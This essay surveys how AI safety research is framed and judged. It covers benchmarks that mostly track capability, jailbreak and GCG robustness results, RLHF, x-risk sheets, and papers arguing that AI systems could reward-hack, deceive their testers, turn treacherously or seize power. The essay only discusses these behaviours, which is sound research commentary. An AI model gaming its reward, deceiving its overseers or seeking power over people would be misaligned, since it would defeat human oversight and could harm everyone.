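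Confusing the two makes arguments bitter. In one forum dispute about papers from an Anthropic fellowship, some participants took "safetywashing" as a personal attack on researchers they knew to be sincere. Others replied that greenwashing is rarely planned consciously, and that outsiders should be able to ask whether a company's incentives have skewed its research.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability

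Ren and colleagues began with twelve ordinary tests of language models, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a matrix $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the direction along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this works roughly as a weighted average of all twelve. The capability score of model $i$ is

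$$(B\cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This single score captured about 71% of the variation in test results among 26 chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for one of the largest.

They next gave the same models a range of safety tests, scored so that higher always means safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This is 100% if the models rank in the same order on both, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues call anything under 40% low.

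| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
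| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not pursuing gain ruthlessly in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" concludes that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely measure capability, so a developer can improve its results on those by training a bigger model. The negative correlations with capability point to problems that scale makes worse, though WMDP's is almost guaranteed because the benchmark is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

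Small choices of metric can make a large difference. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One popular measure, the Brier score, splits into two parts. If $p_c$ is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence $c$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c-c)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right].$$

The Brier score has two parts. The first measures calibration, and the second shrinks whenever a model gets nearly everything right, regardless of how well calibrated it is. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of the first part had a 20.1% correlation. Both are called calibration measures, but a researcher who compares models by Brier score is mostly comparing their accuracy.

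Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: researchers tailor grant applications, companies want good publicity, and people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. Only the first has much to do with mainstream framing. The third applies equally to people who speak openly about extinction. Scalable oversight, which has some of the highest correlations in the table, was popular mainly with effective altruists at DeepMind and Anthropic and got little attention from researchers elsewhere.

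That result is slightly unfair to scalable oversight, however. Experiments in this area typically test whether some form of help improves a weak judge's performance, and the question set is only material for the test. We learn little about whether the help works from the fact that better models answer more GPQA questions. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations don't separate the effect of the help from the model's own ability.

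They also left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans, which had no well-established benchmarks, so they couldn't test much of what the 2021 roadmap recommends. They point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. For example, a test of whether a model's answers contain an even number of letters would probably have a low correlation too.

Later results support the general warning more than any particular figure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model classifies records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly classified as safe correlated at only 0.16 with the same test. A program that always answered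 "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score.

Wang and colleagues also show how unstable such correlations can be. They found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark with seven models, but the correlation went from −0.64 to 0.02 when they used 18. Ren and colleagues used more than 18 models, but their weaker correlations still deserve some caution. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes gains in capability and safety as only partially correlated and reports that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability more than scale alone would predict. This is encouraging for targeted safety research, provided that people can distinguish it from other work.

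### From altered pixels to jailbreaks

Adversarial robustness is a good test of whether mainstream framings dilute the research agenda, because its advocates always had a justification based on catastrophic risk, while most of the researchers working on it had other reasons. For years, they mainly studied images. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, uses the network's own gradients to find tiny pixel changes that make it misclassify a picture, but a system gaming its own score wouldn't have to keep its changes tiny.

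The method transferred to language models. An attack called GCG also follows gradients, but it searches for text that makes a chatbot answer harmful requests when added to the prompt. Ren and colleagues treat the two attacks as direct counterparts. On both, more capable models were no more robust and if anything slightly less so. The correlation between capability and robustness was −41.8% for the image attack, −28.4% for GCG and −31.4% for jailbreaks written by people. Safety researchers can make a difference on a problem that doesn't go away with scale, and Ren and colleagues cite several methods that made models much more robust without making them more capable in general.

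Other robustness benchmarks had stopped measuring anything distinct from capability. ANLI consists of language puzzles chosen because they fooled the best models of the time, and by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading sentences to an older language test. Its correlation was 65.5%, against 61.7% for the parts of the older test it was built on, so the adversarial changes did not make it any less correlated with capability. This happened as models improved, without anyone relabelling the work.

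Robustness research has therefore helped with one route to catastrophe, in which a malicious person gets a model to help with a weapon. It has helped less with cases where the AI itself is the adversary. Jailbreak research may help to build a monitor that another AI can't fool, which would be valuable in those cases, but a jailbreak is still a user's attack on a model that otherwise behaves as intended. People who think misaligned AI will kill everyone no matter who builds it sometimes call misuse a distraction, and for them $r$ is small here. It could be quite large for someone who fears engineered pandemics, in which case the years spent on pixels look worthwhile.

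### From safety method to product technique

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, came from people who were worried about advanced AI. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues published an influential version in 2017, a year after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". People compare pairs of a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This is useful because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

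In many papers, "alignment" came to mean that a model gives answers people like. Ren and colleagues found that this is hard to distinguish from capability. The correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. Some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench. People prefer intelligent assistants, so a company that trains a smarter one can report better alignment. The commenter who worked for Hendrycks had made a similar point under Scholl's post, calling "alignment" a slippery word for something that can improve with no clear reduction in existential risk.

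An alignment researcher could answer that the danger lies in unusual situations, where a system might stay competent while its goals go wrong. Ren and colleagues reply that current benchmarks don't capture such cases, if they exist. Both can be right, in which case researchers can learn little from the scores about the danger that originally motivated the research.

Human feedback helped efforts to prevent catastrophe by giving developers a practical way to make models refuse dangerous requests and giving researchers a realistic setting in which to study reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. But it depends on people being able to judge what they see, and they couldn't do that with a system that knew much more than they did. It may reward flattery, though the evidence for this is mixed, since sycophancy rose with capability almost as strongly in models without chat training. Human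 feedback also made chatbots worth paying for, which probably brought more money and urgency into the race that its inventors feared.

Whether the balance is positive depends on how soon companies would have found something similar without the safety researchers, and nobody knows that. So the sign of $r$ is uncertain for this work, unlike for robustness. But mainstream framing is hardly to blame, because the inventors feared catastrophe and a candid sentence about extinction in the 2017 paper would not have made the method less profitable.

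### Who decides what the field is for

The history of human feedback supports the view that work should be judged by its content and not its motive. In one forum discussion of academic safety groups, a participant argued that some research not motivated by existential risk is more relevant to it than some research that is. Another had spent about two hours reading academics' papers and websites, and could quickly summarise the work but could not tell why anyone was doing it. A third said the motive is often a mixture of an interesting problem, a student's tastes and some thoughts about safety. A funder who required work to be motivated purely by existential risk would have trouble finding any and would miss useful papers.

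Safety evaluation may also underuse adjacent academic work. Yu and colleagues found that only five of 210 benchmarks drew on well-documented problems such as distribution shift, which robustness researchers have studied for years. If mainstream framings were diluting the agenda, we would expect mainstream ML topics to be very common in safety benchmarks, but these were rare.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that the broad definition of AI safety is right, so "dilution" is largely a misdescription. They think a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help to reduce harm. They argue that a definition limited to catastrophe fails the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present systems. If two teams ran the same experiments, only the team that added a premise about future systems would count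 as doing safety research. The researchers who add that premise will mostly be those who already believe the catastrophic case, so the narrow definition works as gatekeeping. They also point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data.

They also argue that limiting "safety" to future catastrophes can itself enable safetywashing, because a company can then talk about safety constantly while resisting regulation of what it sells today.

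Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a continuation of the work that made aircraft and medicines safer, so they regard the focus on extinction as a recent narrowing of the field. They think this focus may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the extinction argument. Their review shows that the field is varied but doesn't test any of these effects. They also say that existential risk still deserves serious study.

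The two sides disagree about who founded the field. Researchers were building classifiers that tolerate noisy data long before anyone called that work AI safety, and in their view, people worried about extinction borrowed robustness from them. The people worried about extinction can reply that they built "AI safety" into a cause with donors, and that Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that the phrase has had its catastrophic meaning from the start.

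Commenting on Scholl's post, Andrew Critch wanted people to say "existential safety" more often, a term that would let both sides keep their meaning. His earlier paper with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), treats the overlap with present-day safety and ethics as an advantage because it makes collaboration easier. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to the separate term, since their argument is meant to apply to any discipline devoted only to existential risk, whatever its name.

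To people who fear that catastrophic risks will be neglected, they reply that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority. Under the broad definition, funders would rank every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Work on catastrophic risks could still rank first, though they suspect that it often wouldn't.

Two funders can agree on the definition of AI safety and still rank projects in opposite orders because they disagree about the risk of human extinction. Suppose one project would prevent 500 deaths from faulty medical software, and another would remove one part in 100,000 of the extinction risk. With eight billion people alive, a funder who puts that risk at 5% should expect the second project to save 4,000 lives, while one who puts it at 0.1% should expect 80. A hospital could also count the 500 deaths, whereas the one part in 100,000 is a guess that no benchmark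 can check. A committee that asks for evidence will therefore tend to choose the medical software, even if some of its members put the extinction risk at 5%.

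## Stating a catastrophic motivation in papers, grant proposals and peer review

Conference reviewers, like the committee that preferred the medical software, tend to favour claims they can check. The student who studies reward hacking in traffic simulators out of fear of extinction will face such reviewers after finishing the paper. The theorem and experiments will be settled by then, and the student will only have to decide whether and where to state the motive.

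### Where the motive can go

| Place | What the student might write | What could go wrong in review |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Only the case for better traffic control | Very little, unless a reviewer wonders why the method is so cautious |
| A sentence in the introduction | The same fault in a far more capable system could end human control | A reviewer marks the claim as unsupported |
| An impact statement | A paragraph on what the method might mean for future systems | A reviewer skims it, or asks what it has to do with traffic |
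| An appendix | Two pages that connect the penalty to loss of control | Nobody reads it |
| A separate position paper | The whole argument, with few or no experiments | A reviewer calls it speculation |

The sentence in the introduction needs a citation because no result from a traffic simulator can support it. "Carlsmith has argued that such a fault could end human control" is a claim about the literature, so a reviewer can confirm it in a minute without agreeing with Carlsmith.

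Catastrophic risk is on topic in an impact statement, which is meant for discussing consequences. ICML requires one but offers a stock sentence for authors who think nothing needs highlighting, and a student who uses it will look like thousands of others. Reviewers don't have to read appendices, so stating the motivation there is safe but a poor way to communicate it.

Anonymous review makes candour less risky than it is in a job interview, because a reviewer who finds a sentence about extinction ridiculous can reject the paper but doesn't know who wrote it. Researchers are more exposed when they write under their own names. Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, listed on his academic website an interest in work that could "reduce the risk of human extinction" from out-of-control AI systems.

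### Fifteen questions about existential risk

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a more structured kind of appendix, the x-risk sheet. It was meant to help researchers work out how a paper affects existential risk, and to make open discussion of the subject normal in mainstream ML. It has fifteen questions, seven that call for written answers and eight with boxes to tick.

The first half covers how the work might make advanced AI safer. Authors describe which dangers it reduces directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and a future scenario in which it could prevent a "sudden, large-scale loss of life". They tick a box if the results are fragile, if no system could plausibly do the task much better than people, if the method depends on human reliability, or if it reduces performance so much that companies under competitive pressure would drop it. A tick usually counts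 against the paper. The second half covers capabilities externalities. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and must then name a way it could hasten the danger.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One is "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", which trains image classifiers on the most damaging small changes an attacker can find. In its sheet, they connect this work to AI systems that game their own scores, but concede that the paper's limit on the size of the attacker's changes may not be relevant there. They tick the box on competitive pressure because the method makes models less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. They list as a possible harm that other research on adversarial training has improved language models.

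The first question on the sheet is how a work "is intended" to reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered it on behalf of researchers who may never have intended to reduce that risk. The answer is still informative, because a method can be relevant to extinction whatever its inventors intended. A completed sheet therefore describes the possible uses of a result but needn't disclose anyone's motive.

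### Whether any paper could pass

The main objection to the sheets is that almost any paper can invent a link to existential risk. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which tests how well language models predict events, includes a sheet completed by its authors. According to the sheet, the work could improve decisions and collective intelligence, lowering the risk of conflicts that would speed up the use of AI in weapons. This is possible, but a paper on a better spam filter could make a similar argument, that fewer scams would increase trust in what people read and so help leaders act more wisely in a crisis.

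Hendrycks and Mazeika deliberately invited indirect links. They think it "simplistic" to demand that every project reduce a risk directly, because accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes. Their instructions suggest more than two dozen contributing factors that a paper might affect, including whistleblowers, documentation and safety culture. This reasonably describes how industrial accidents happen, but the list is long enough that someone writing about a spam filter could easily find a factor to cite.

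Their mathematics also makes weak links look valuable. They write risk as

$$\text{Risk}=\frac{\text{Hazard}\times\text{Exposure}\times\text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}},$$

and point out that if people lose control of a powerful AI, their ability to cope may be zero. The risk is then limitless. The equation is only notional, but someone who took it literally would have no way to prefer a strong link to a weak one, since any reduction in a limitless risk seems worth having.

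A second, more useful formula measures reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has $k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1% a year, the average wait for one is about 100 years, and adding a nine extends it to about 1,000. Small gains in reliability could therefore matter a great deal, provided they apply to the system that might cause the catastrophe. Researchers can claim in a sheet that they do, but filling in the sheet doesn't test that claim.

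The second half of the sheet gives some protection against invented links. One box is for work that helps with general classification or efficiency, which the spam filter obviously does. However, none of the five worked examples shows a paper failing. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked only 6 of the 40 boxes, and concluded each time that the paper improved safety more than capabilities. For a theoretical paper on power-seeking, they answered "N/A" to the question of how it could make matters worse. They had chosen papers they thought reduced risk, so the good marks are no surprise, but a sheet for a paper that did badly would have tested the questions better.

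A commenter on Scholl's post predicted that the sheets would teach more authors to claim a safety benefit, assuming that readers would let weak claims pass. But a written claim is at least easier to attack than an unstated one. For example, a critic of one method for detecting trojans could start with its sheet, which says that the work could be irrelevant if today's planted trojans differ greatly from hidden behaviour in advanced AI.

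The sheets seem to have largely fallen out of use, and papers from mid-2024 onwards that include one are hard to find. Hendrycks and Mazeika both co-wrote the forecasting paper, so its sheet isn't evidence that the idea spread beyond their own circle. Researchers may have decided that a questionnaire on existential risk could only annoy reviewers, or they may equally have disliked filling in another form.

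### A rejection at ICML and an acceptance at ICLR

Arguing for the catastrophic case is harder than mentioning it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) tried to restate the case in terms that ML researchers use. They argue that training on human ratings could lead to reward hacking that becomes subtler once a model has learned how people test it, to goals that differ from the intended ones, and eventually to a treacherous turn.

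Richard Ngo's team submitted the paper to ICML in 2023. The reviewers apparently liked it, but the committee's chair rejected it. The fullest surviving record of the decision is a tweet by Ngo, reproduced in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a post from a forum devoted to mocking people like him. According to the tweet, ICML accepted position papers in principle, but the team's main concerns were too "speculative", which made the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work".

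The forum's participants were delighted. One said that gatekeepers are there "to keep the barbarians out", and another was alarmed that reviewers might have understood the paper and approved of it. The post also relayed a sneer at a sentence in the abstract about how misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world". These were anonymous people on a hostile forum, and perhaps few of them were ML researchers, but their comments are a fair sample of the ridicule that authors worry about.

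ICLR accepted the paper the following year. The published version, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), differs from the one that the team had posted online in September 2023:

| | September 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the abstract calls the systems at issue | "AGIs" | "hypothetical AGI systems" at first, then "AGIs" |
| Loss of human control | Stated in the abstract | Absent from the abstract |
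| What could threaten civilisation | "risks" | "accident risks" |
| Research directions | A section of the main text | An appendix |

The abstract no longer included the sentence about human control that the forum had mocked, and the introduction now used vocabulary from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". An appendix described ways AGIs might take control of "key levers of power". The three restored the sentence to the abstract when they revised the paper in 2025.

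The nine-page limit explains why some material moved to appendices, but not why "risks" became "accident risks", which is longer. Someone probably wanted a milder tone, either a reviewer or the authors in anticipation of one. The change was small, though. The main text of the ICLR version still states the catastrophic case plainly, saying that misaligned AGIs would gain power "at the expense of humanity's own power" and calling the deployment of power-seeking AGIs an "unacceptable risk".

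The paper may have been accepted for reasons other than its milder wording. By then the authors had also added experiments showing that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about its own nature and could always identify which news articles were too recent to have been in its training data. OpenAI released GPT-4 after the ICML deadline, so the original submission can't have included these experiments. The authors also told ICLR's readers that the paper mainly offers conceptual analysis, "as is typical for ICLR position papers". Review is also noisy enough that a second committee might have accepted the first version.

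### A claim in the title

Two years after the rejection, ICML published a much blunter paper co-authored by Krueger, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that the risk doesn't depend on a sudden takeover, because even incremental improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thinking in each of them.

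Here the wording became stronger between the preprint and the conference version. The preprint, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), had the subtitle "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", which names a topic, whereas the conference title makes a claim about everyone alive.

The format probably helped, because ICML had introduced a separate track for position papers in 2024 and the track's reviewers knew they were judging an argument. The argument may also have been easier to accept than Ngo's. A sceptic who doubts that a trained system would scheme against its makers can still believe that companies and governments will hand over decisions to AI because doing so is cheaper.

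The acceptance shows that a leading ML conference has published a paper with "existential risk" in its title. It doesn't show how many similar papers the track rejected, and opinion about AI had shifted a lot since 2023. The traffic student still gains little from this, because a position paper is a second paper to write, on a subject where a doctoral student has less authority than six established researchers.

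### How often papers mention extinction

There seems to be no published count of how many impact statements mention extinction, nor a good one for safety papers in general. The closest substitute is in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where Critch and Krueger compare their 2020 report with earlier research agendas. They found no direct discussion of existential risk in at least three. One is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Another is the 2015 list of research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, though it includes some discussion of losing control of AI systems. The third is MIRI's agenda on aligning superintelligence with human interests, which is more surprising because MIRI is known for being blunt. That agenda does warn of "catastrophic damage" and an "enormous impact upon humanity".

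In the mid-2010s, even people who worried mainly about superintelligence wrote technical agendas without spelling out the worst outcome. Three documents are too few to show whether ordinary papers also left it out then, let alone whether they do now.

A proper count would also be harder than it sounds. A search for "extinction" would miss the 2021 roadmap's "permanent catastrophes". A search for "catastrophic" would catch papers about self-driving cars, and a search for "existential" that included reference lists would catch anyone who cites Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", as Ngo and colleagues do. Somebody would have to read each passage and decide whether the authors gave extinction as a reason for the work, reported that others fear it, or said they didn't believe in it. Even a careful count would measure only what authors print, so it couldn't distinguish a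 student who leaves the motive out from one who doesn't have it.

### What grant calls ask applicants to say

Grant applicants are not anonymous to the panel, and they know what the funder wants to hear. The US National Science Foundation's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, announced in 2023, used mainstream terms. It asked for systems that withstand extreme events, can be monitored for unsafe behaviour, and can be shown with high confidence to be safe. Open Philanthropy, which worries about existential risk, partly funded the programme.

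An applicant who fears extinction could answer that call honestly without mentioning the fear, since the programme's aim was robust systems and the project would provide them. The call also excluded projects that improve safety only as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. This exclusion resembles the second half of the x-risk sheet, and it shows that a funder can guard against capabilities externalities without asking anyone to believe in a catastrophe.

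Some funders put the motive in the name of the grant. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call asked for "robust and beneficial" AI, but the institute later set up a doctoral fellowship in "AI existential safety". The Alignment Project, a public fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, is more explicit than the 2015 call but less explicit than the fellowship. It funds research on keeping advanced AI under control, and a person could apply out of concern about national security, extinction or faulty software.

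Nobody who applies for a fellowship in existential safety needs to hide a fear of extinction, but applicants without that fear may be tempted to feign it. For example, a student who likes the mathematics of reward hacking and hardly thinks about extinction can write an honest application to the science foundation, but will feel some pressure to profess a concern for humanity's survival when applying to the institute. Funders could reduce this pressure by asking how the results would bear on existential risk, regardless of the applicant's motives. Applicants could still exaggerate their answers, as they could on an x-risk sheet, but the panel could challenge those answers more easily than a statement of motive.

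Public and philanthropic funding often support the same person. In their acknowledgements, Hendrycks and Mazeika thank both the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy for fellowships that supported Hendrycks. His public fellowship evidently didn't prevent him from writing a paper with "X-Risk" in the title.

### Not submitting at all

Many people who fear extinction avoid the problem by never sending their work to an ML conference. Krueger's *Publish or Perish*, posted in March 2023, condenses several conversations with safety researchers outside universities into one. The researchers say they don't need to write ML papers, don't know how and don't want to. Krueger answers that strangers might have useful expertise and that the researchers could learn to write papers or hire someone to help, and concludes that funders should make their money conditional on "legible outputs".

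Nobody in this conversation says that reviewers would reject a paper for mentioning extinction. Krueger was summarising from memory, and people may not volunteer that they fear ridicule. Still, the reasons they gave are about effort, skill and audience, so friendlier reviewers would not have changed much.

Krueger also suggested, cynically, that not publishing creates a "moat", because people who want to work on the topic have to come to its founders, and no better-trained rival demolishes the work. Commenters found this far-fetched. One said that anyone can read a forum post for free, and that researchers who don't publish in journals get fewer citations and make their ideas easier to steal. A simpler explanation was that writing papers is boring, so people exaggerate how much effort it takes. Krueger replied that, whatever anyone intended, not publishing reduced competition and gave people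 less reason to write clearly.

The most serious reply came from a commenter who worked on alignment and neuroscience, and who thought that preparing conference papers could cut the amount of research done on some projects by half or more. The commenter argued that climate modellers should spend most of their time talking to each other in their own jargon, and that other people can explain the results to the public. The commenter also claimed to have reached more neuroscientists through blog posts and direct contact than papers would have.

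Others answered that this was an unusually energetic person, and that most newcomers need a publication record before anyone takes them seriously. One argued that researchers systematically misjudge whether publishing is worthwhile because publication is a public good. If a paper takes its author four weeks, saves the author one week through useful comments, and saves strangers ten, the author loses time but the field gains it overall. The same person thought that a lot of forum research that feels like progress would be "quickly demolished" in peer review because it repeats work its authors haven't heard of. Several people could accept a properly written preprint, which skips peer review, as a compromise. Someone who reviewed the post about two years later saw "significant movement" towards publishing.

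A minority object to publishing for a different reason. They think most alignment results also help companies build more capable models, so publishing them brings the danger closer, and a paper that wins a prize at NeurIPS could do more harm than one nobody reads.

Authors can also bypass the conferences by submitting to a specialist journal. The announcement *An alignment journal coming soon* calls peer review in alignment research "particularly fragmented" and describes "significant gaps" between the existing venues. An author who submitted to such a journal would not have to explain why anyone should worry about advanced AI. But a sceptical ML researcher will give less weight to the approval of reviewers who already share the author's premise, so the journal may improve the research more than the field's standing.

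### Whether readers are owed the motive

Researchers disclose who paid for their work because money can influence which results they look for and how they describe them. Critics of experiments on "rogue" AI have warned that fear of catastrophe can do the same, and readers who know about the fear can watch for its influence. By this argument, sceptics should want researchers to disclose the fear even more than those who share it do.

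The opposing view is that a result should be judged without regard to its author's motive. A proof that a penalty limits reward hacking is correct or incorrect whether or not its author fears extinction. Conferences hide names and funding from reviewers so that they will judge only the work, and a declared fear of extinction would draw their attention back to the author. Reviewers also could not verify the declaration, and many researchers have several motives, which are hard to state accurately.

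Both sides are right about different parts of a paper. The motive adds nothing to a theorem, but it matters more when the author has to interpret ambiguous behaviour, such as whether a model was trying to deceive its testers or had only misunderstood the question. It also matters to the section on limitations, because an author who fears extinction can reach a different view of which weakness in a method is the worst.

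The student can separate a claim about the research from a personal motive. A reviewer can ask for an argument or a citation to support "The same fault could be dangerous in more capable systems", but has no use for "I chose this problem because I am afraid of human extinction". The student could state the motive in the acknowledgements, which reviewers don't see. Readers would then learn the motive, and no reviewer could have rejected the paper because of it, though a reviewer who recognised the paper later might suspect that the student had deliberately withheld the motive until after review.

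## How safety organisations changed their message after 2023

From 2023 onwards, several well-known safety organisations began to lead with the risk of extinction or took an old warning to a new audience. By late 2026, the heads of some AI companies were publishing warnings of their own. ML researchers were seldom the safety organisations' main intended audience, so any effect the change had on researchers was largely a by-product.

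### The Center for AI Safety and the extinction statement

In the abstract of their 2021 roadmap, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that "safety for ML should be a leading research priority". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, released a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The earlier appeal was for researchers to take up a subject, whereas the 2023 statement was addressed to everyone and named the possible outcome. The roadmap was a paper by four researchers, not a Center publication, so strictly speaking the change was in what Hendrycks chose to emphasise.

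The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories any ML researcher would recognise, including Hinton and Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists; people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning; and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. Students who had thought the subject disreputable in 2022 could now see that some of the people who wrote their textbooks took it seriously.

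So many people could sign the sentence partly because it contains no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign alongside someone who puts it at 90%, and a company could sign without changing its plans. The sentence states the danger candidly but leaves out what any signatory would do about it. Leahy and Alfour asked for that information later that year.

The Center for AI Safety continued to discuss other subjects. In the press release, Hendrycks also mentioned malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks. In late 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described a benchmark of paid projects in fields such as architecture and game design. The best AI agent could fully automate 2.5% of these projects. The same issue reported on a public call to ban superintelligence.

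### MIRI changes its audience

MIRI had warned of extinction for years, so its message about the danger hardly changed. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, MIRI wrote that it had mostly done alignment research and outreach to "the sort of people who might do relevant technical work". It said policy and communications would now probably take priority over research, and that its policy work would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

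MIRI had reversed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They turned to alignment around 2003. By 2020, Soares had concluded that a research push begun three years earlier had "largely failed".

MIRI gave several reasons for the change in 2023:

- GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which suggested that world-destroying AI might need few further advances in algorithms.
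- Its researchers expected AGI soon. The median answer in a poll that autumn was nine years.
- It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time.
- Outsiders had taken the argument better than expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for a shutdown, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Public statements by Hinton and Bengio seemed "pivotal". At a Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to a doomsday scenario.

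MIRI still thought its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. Most of the reasons for the change in message concern events in AI and politics, and an organisation that speaks up because conditions look favourable may go quiet when they no longer do. But MIRI also called honesty "a good default", and didn't make that depend on how people reacted.

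A footnote to the update records that one staff member, Lisa, disagreed. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and to offer technical, ideally empirical, arguments to government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, rather than philosophical arguments to the public. She expected more from "an academic/research consensus on safety risks" than from regulation in the next one to three years. Her position resembles the old argument for legitimacy, although MIRI is one of the most candid organisations in the field.

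A commenter argued that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, people who had insisted that it was too hard would lose the credibility they needed for any other warning. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes anyway, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

In May 2024, MIRI said in its *2024 Communications Strategy* that its objective was to persuade major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Several people had told its communications manager that MIRI should be more diplomatic and protect its credibility by not seeming weird. The manager answered that many other organisations were already doing this, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave "the watered-down version of the message" in public, which left "a void at the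 candid end of the communication spectrum". MIRI also argued that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that a softened message could not motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wanted. It accepted that people might ignore it or stop inviting it for a while. If governments weren't ready to shut anything down, MIRI wanted them to at least create an "off-switch" that would let them do so later.

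Under this plan, the main role of ML researchers, whom MIRI had once hoped to recruit, was to find mistakes in its arguments. The main audience was policymakers, followed by their advisers, especially those with experience in national security, and the general public. MIRI didn't expect to win over a supermajority of recognised AI experts and didn't think it had to. It still wanted to argue with very technical people, because only they could hold its claims to a high standard.

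Later in 2024, Mitch, a former English teacher on MIRI's communications team, described the team's rules for writing in *Communications in Hard Mode*. Staff avoided euphemisms, weak arguments and "haggling tactics", such as demanding a long halt in the hope of getting a compromise. The rules were hard to follow, and Mitch was disappointed by how little the team had published in six months.

A commenter on that post thought MIRI was needlessly damaging its credibility, because saying "if we build it we all die" overstates what anyone knows and lets opponents mock the speaker as foolish or dishonest. The commenter said it would be enough to report that some experts put the risk near 99% and others near 1%, since even a 50% chance of everyone dying should alarm people. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that MIRI speaks only for itself and that appealing to consensus was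 the strategy of the Center for AI Safety's statement. Both approaches are honest, but they suit different audiences. An ML researcher can check a claim about what experts believe, and may be one of those experts. MIRI's own estimate gives the researcher a definite position to argue with, but little reason to accept it without the supporting argument.

### ControlAI's briefings

Leahy and Alfour ran Conjecture when they published their ethical argument against hiding one's beliefs in 2023. Alfour later devised a campaign for ControlAI, an advocacy group, to tell lawmakers about extinction risk directly. As Alfour (2026) describes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, ControlAI sends politicians unsolicited emails, gives in-person briefings to those who reply, and asks them to support a public statement. The evidence Alfour shows politicians most often is the 2023 extinction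 statement, so the scientists who signed it are helping to persuade them.

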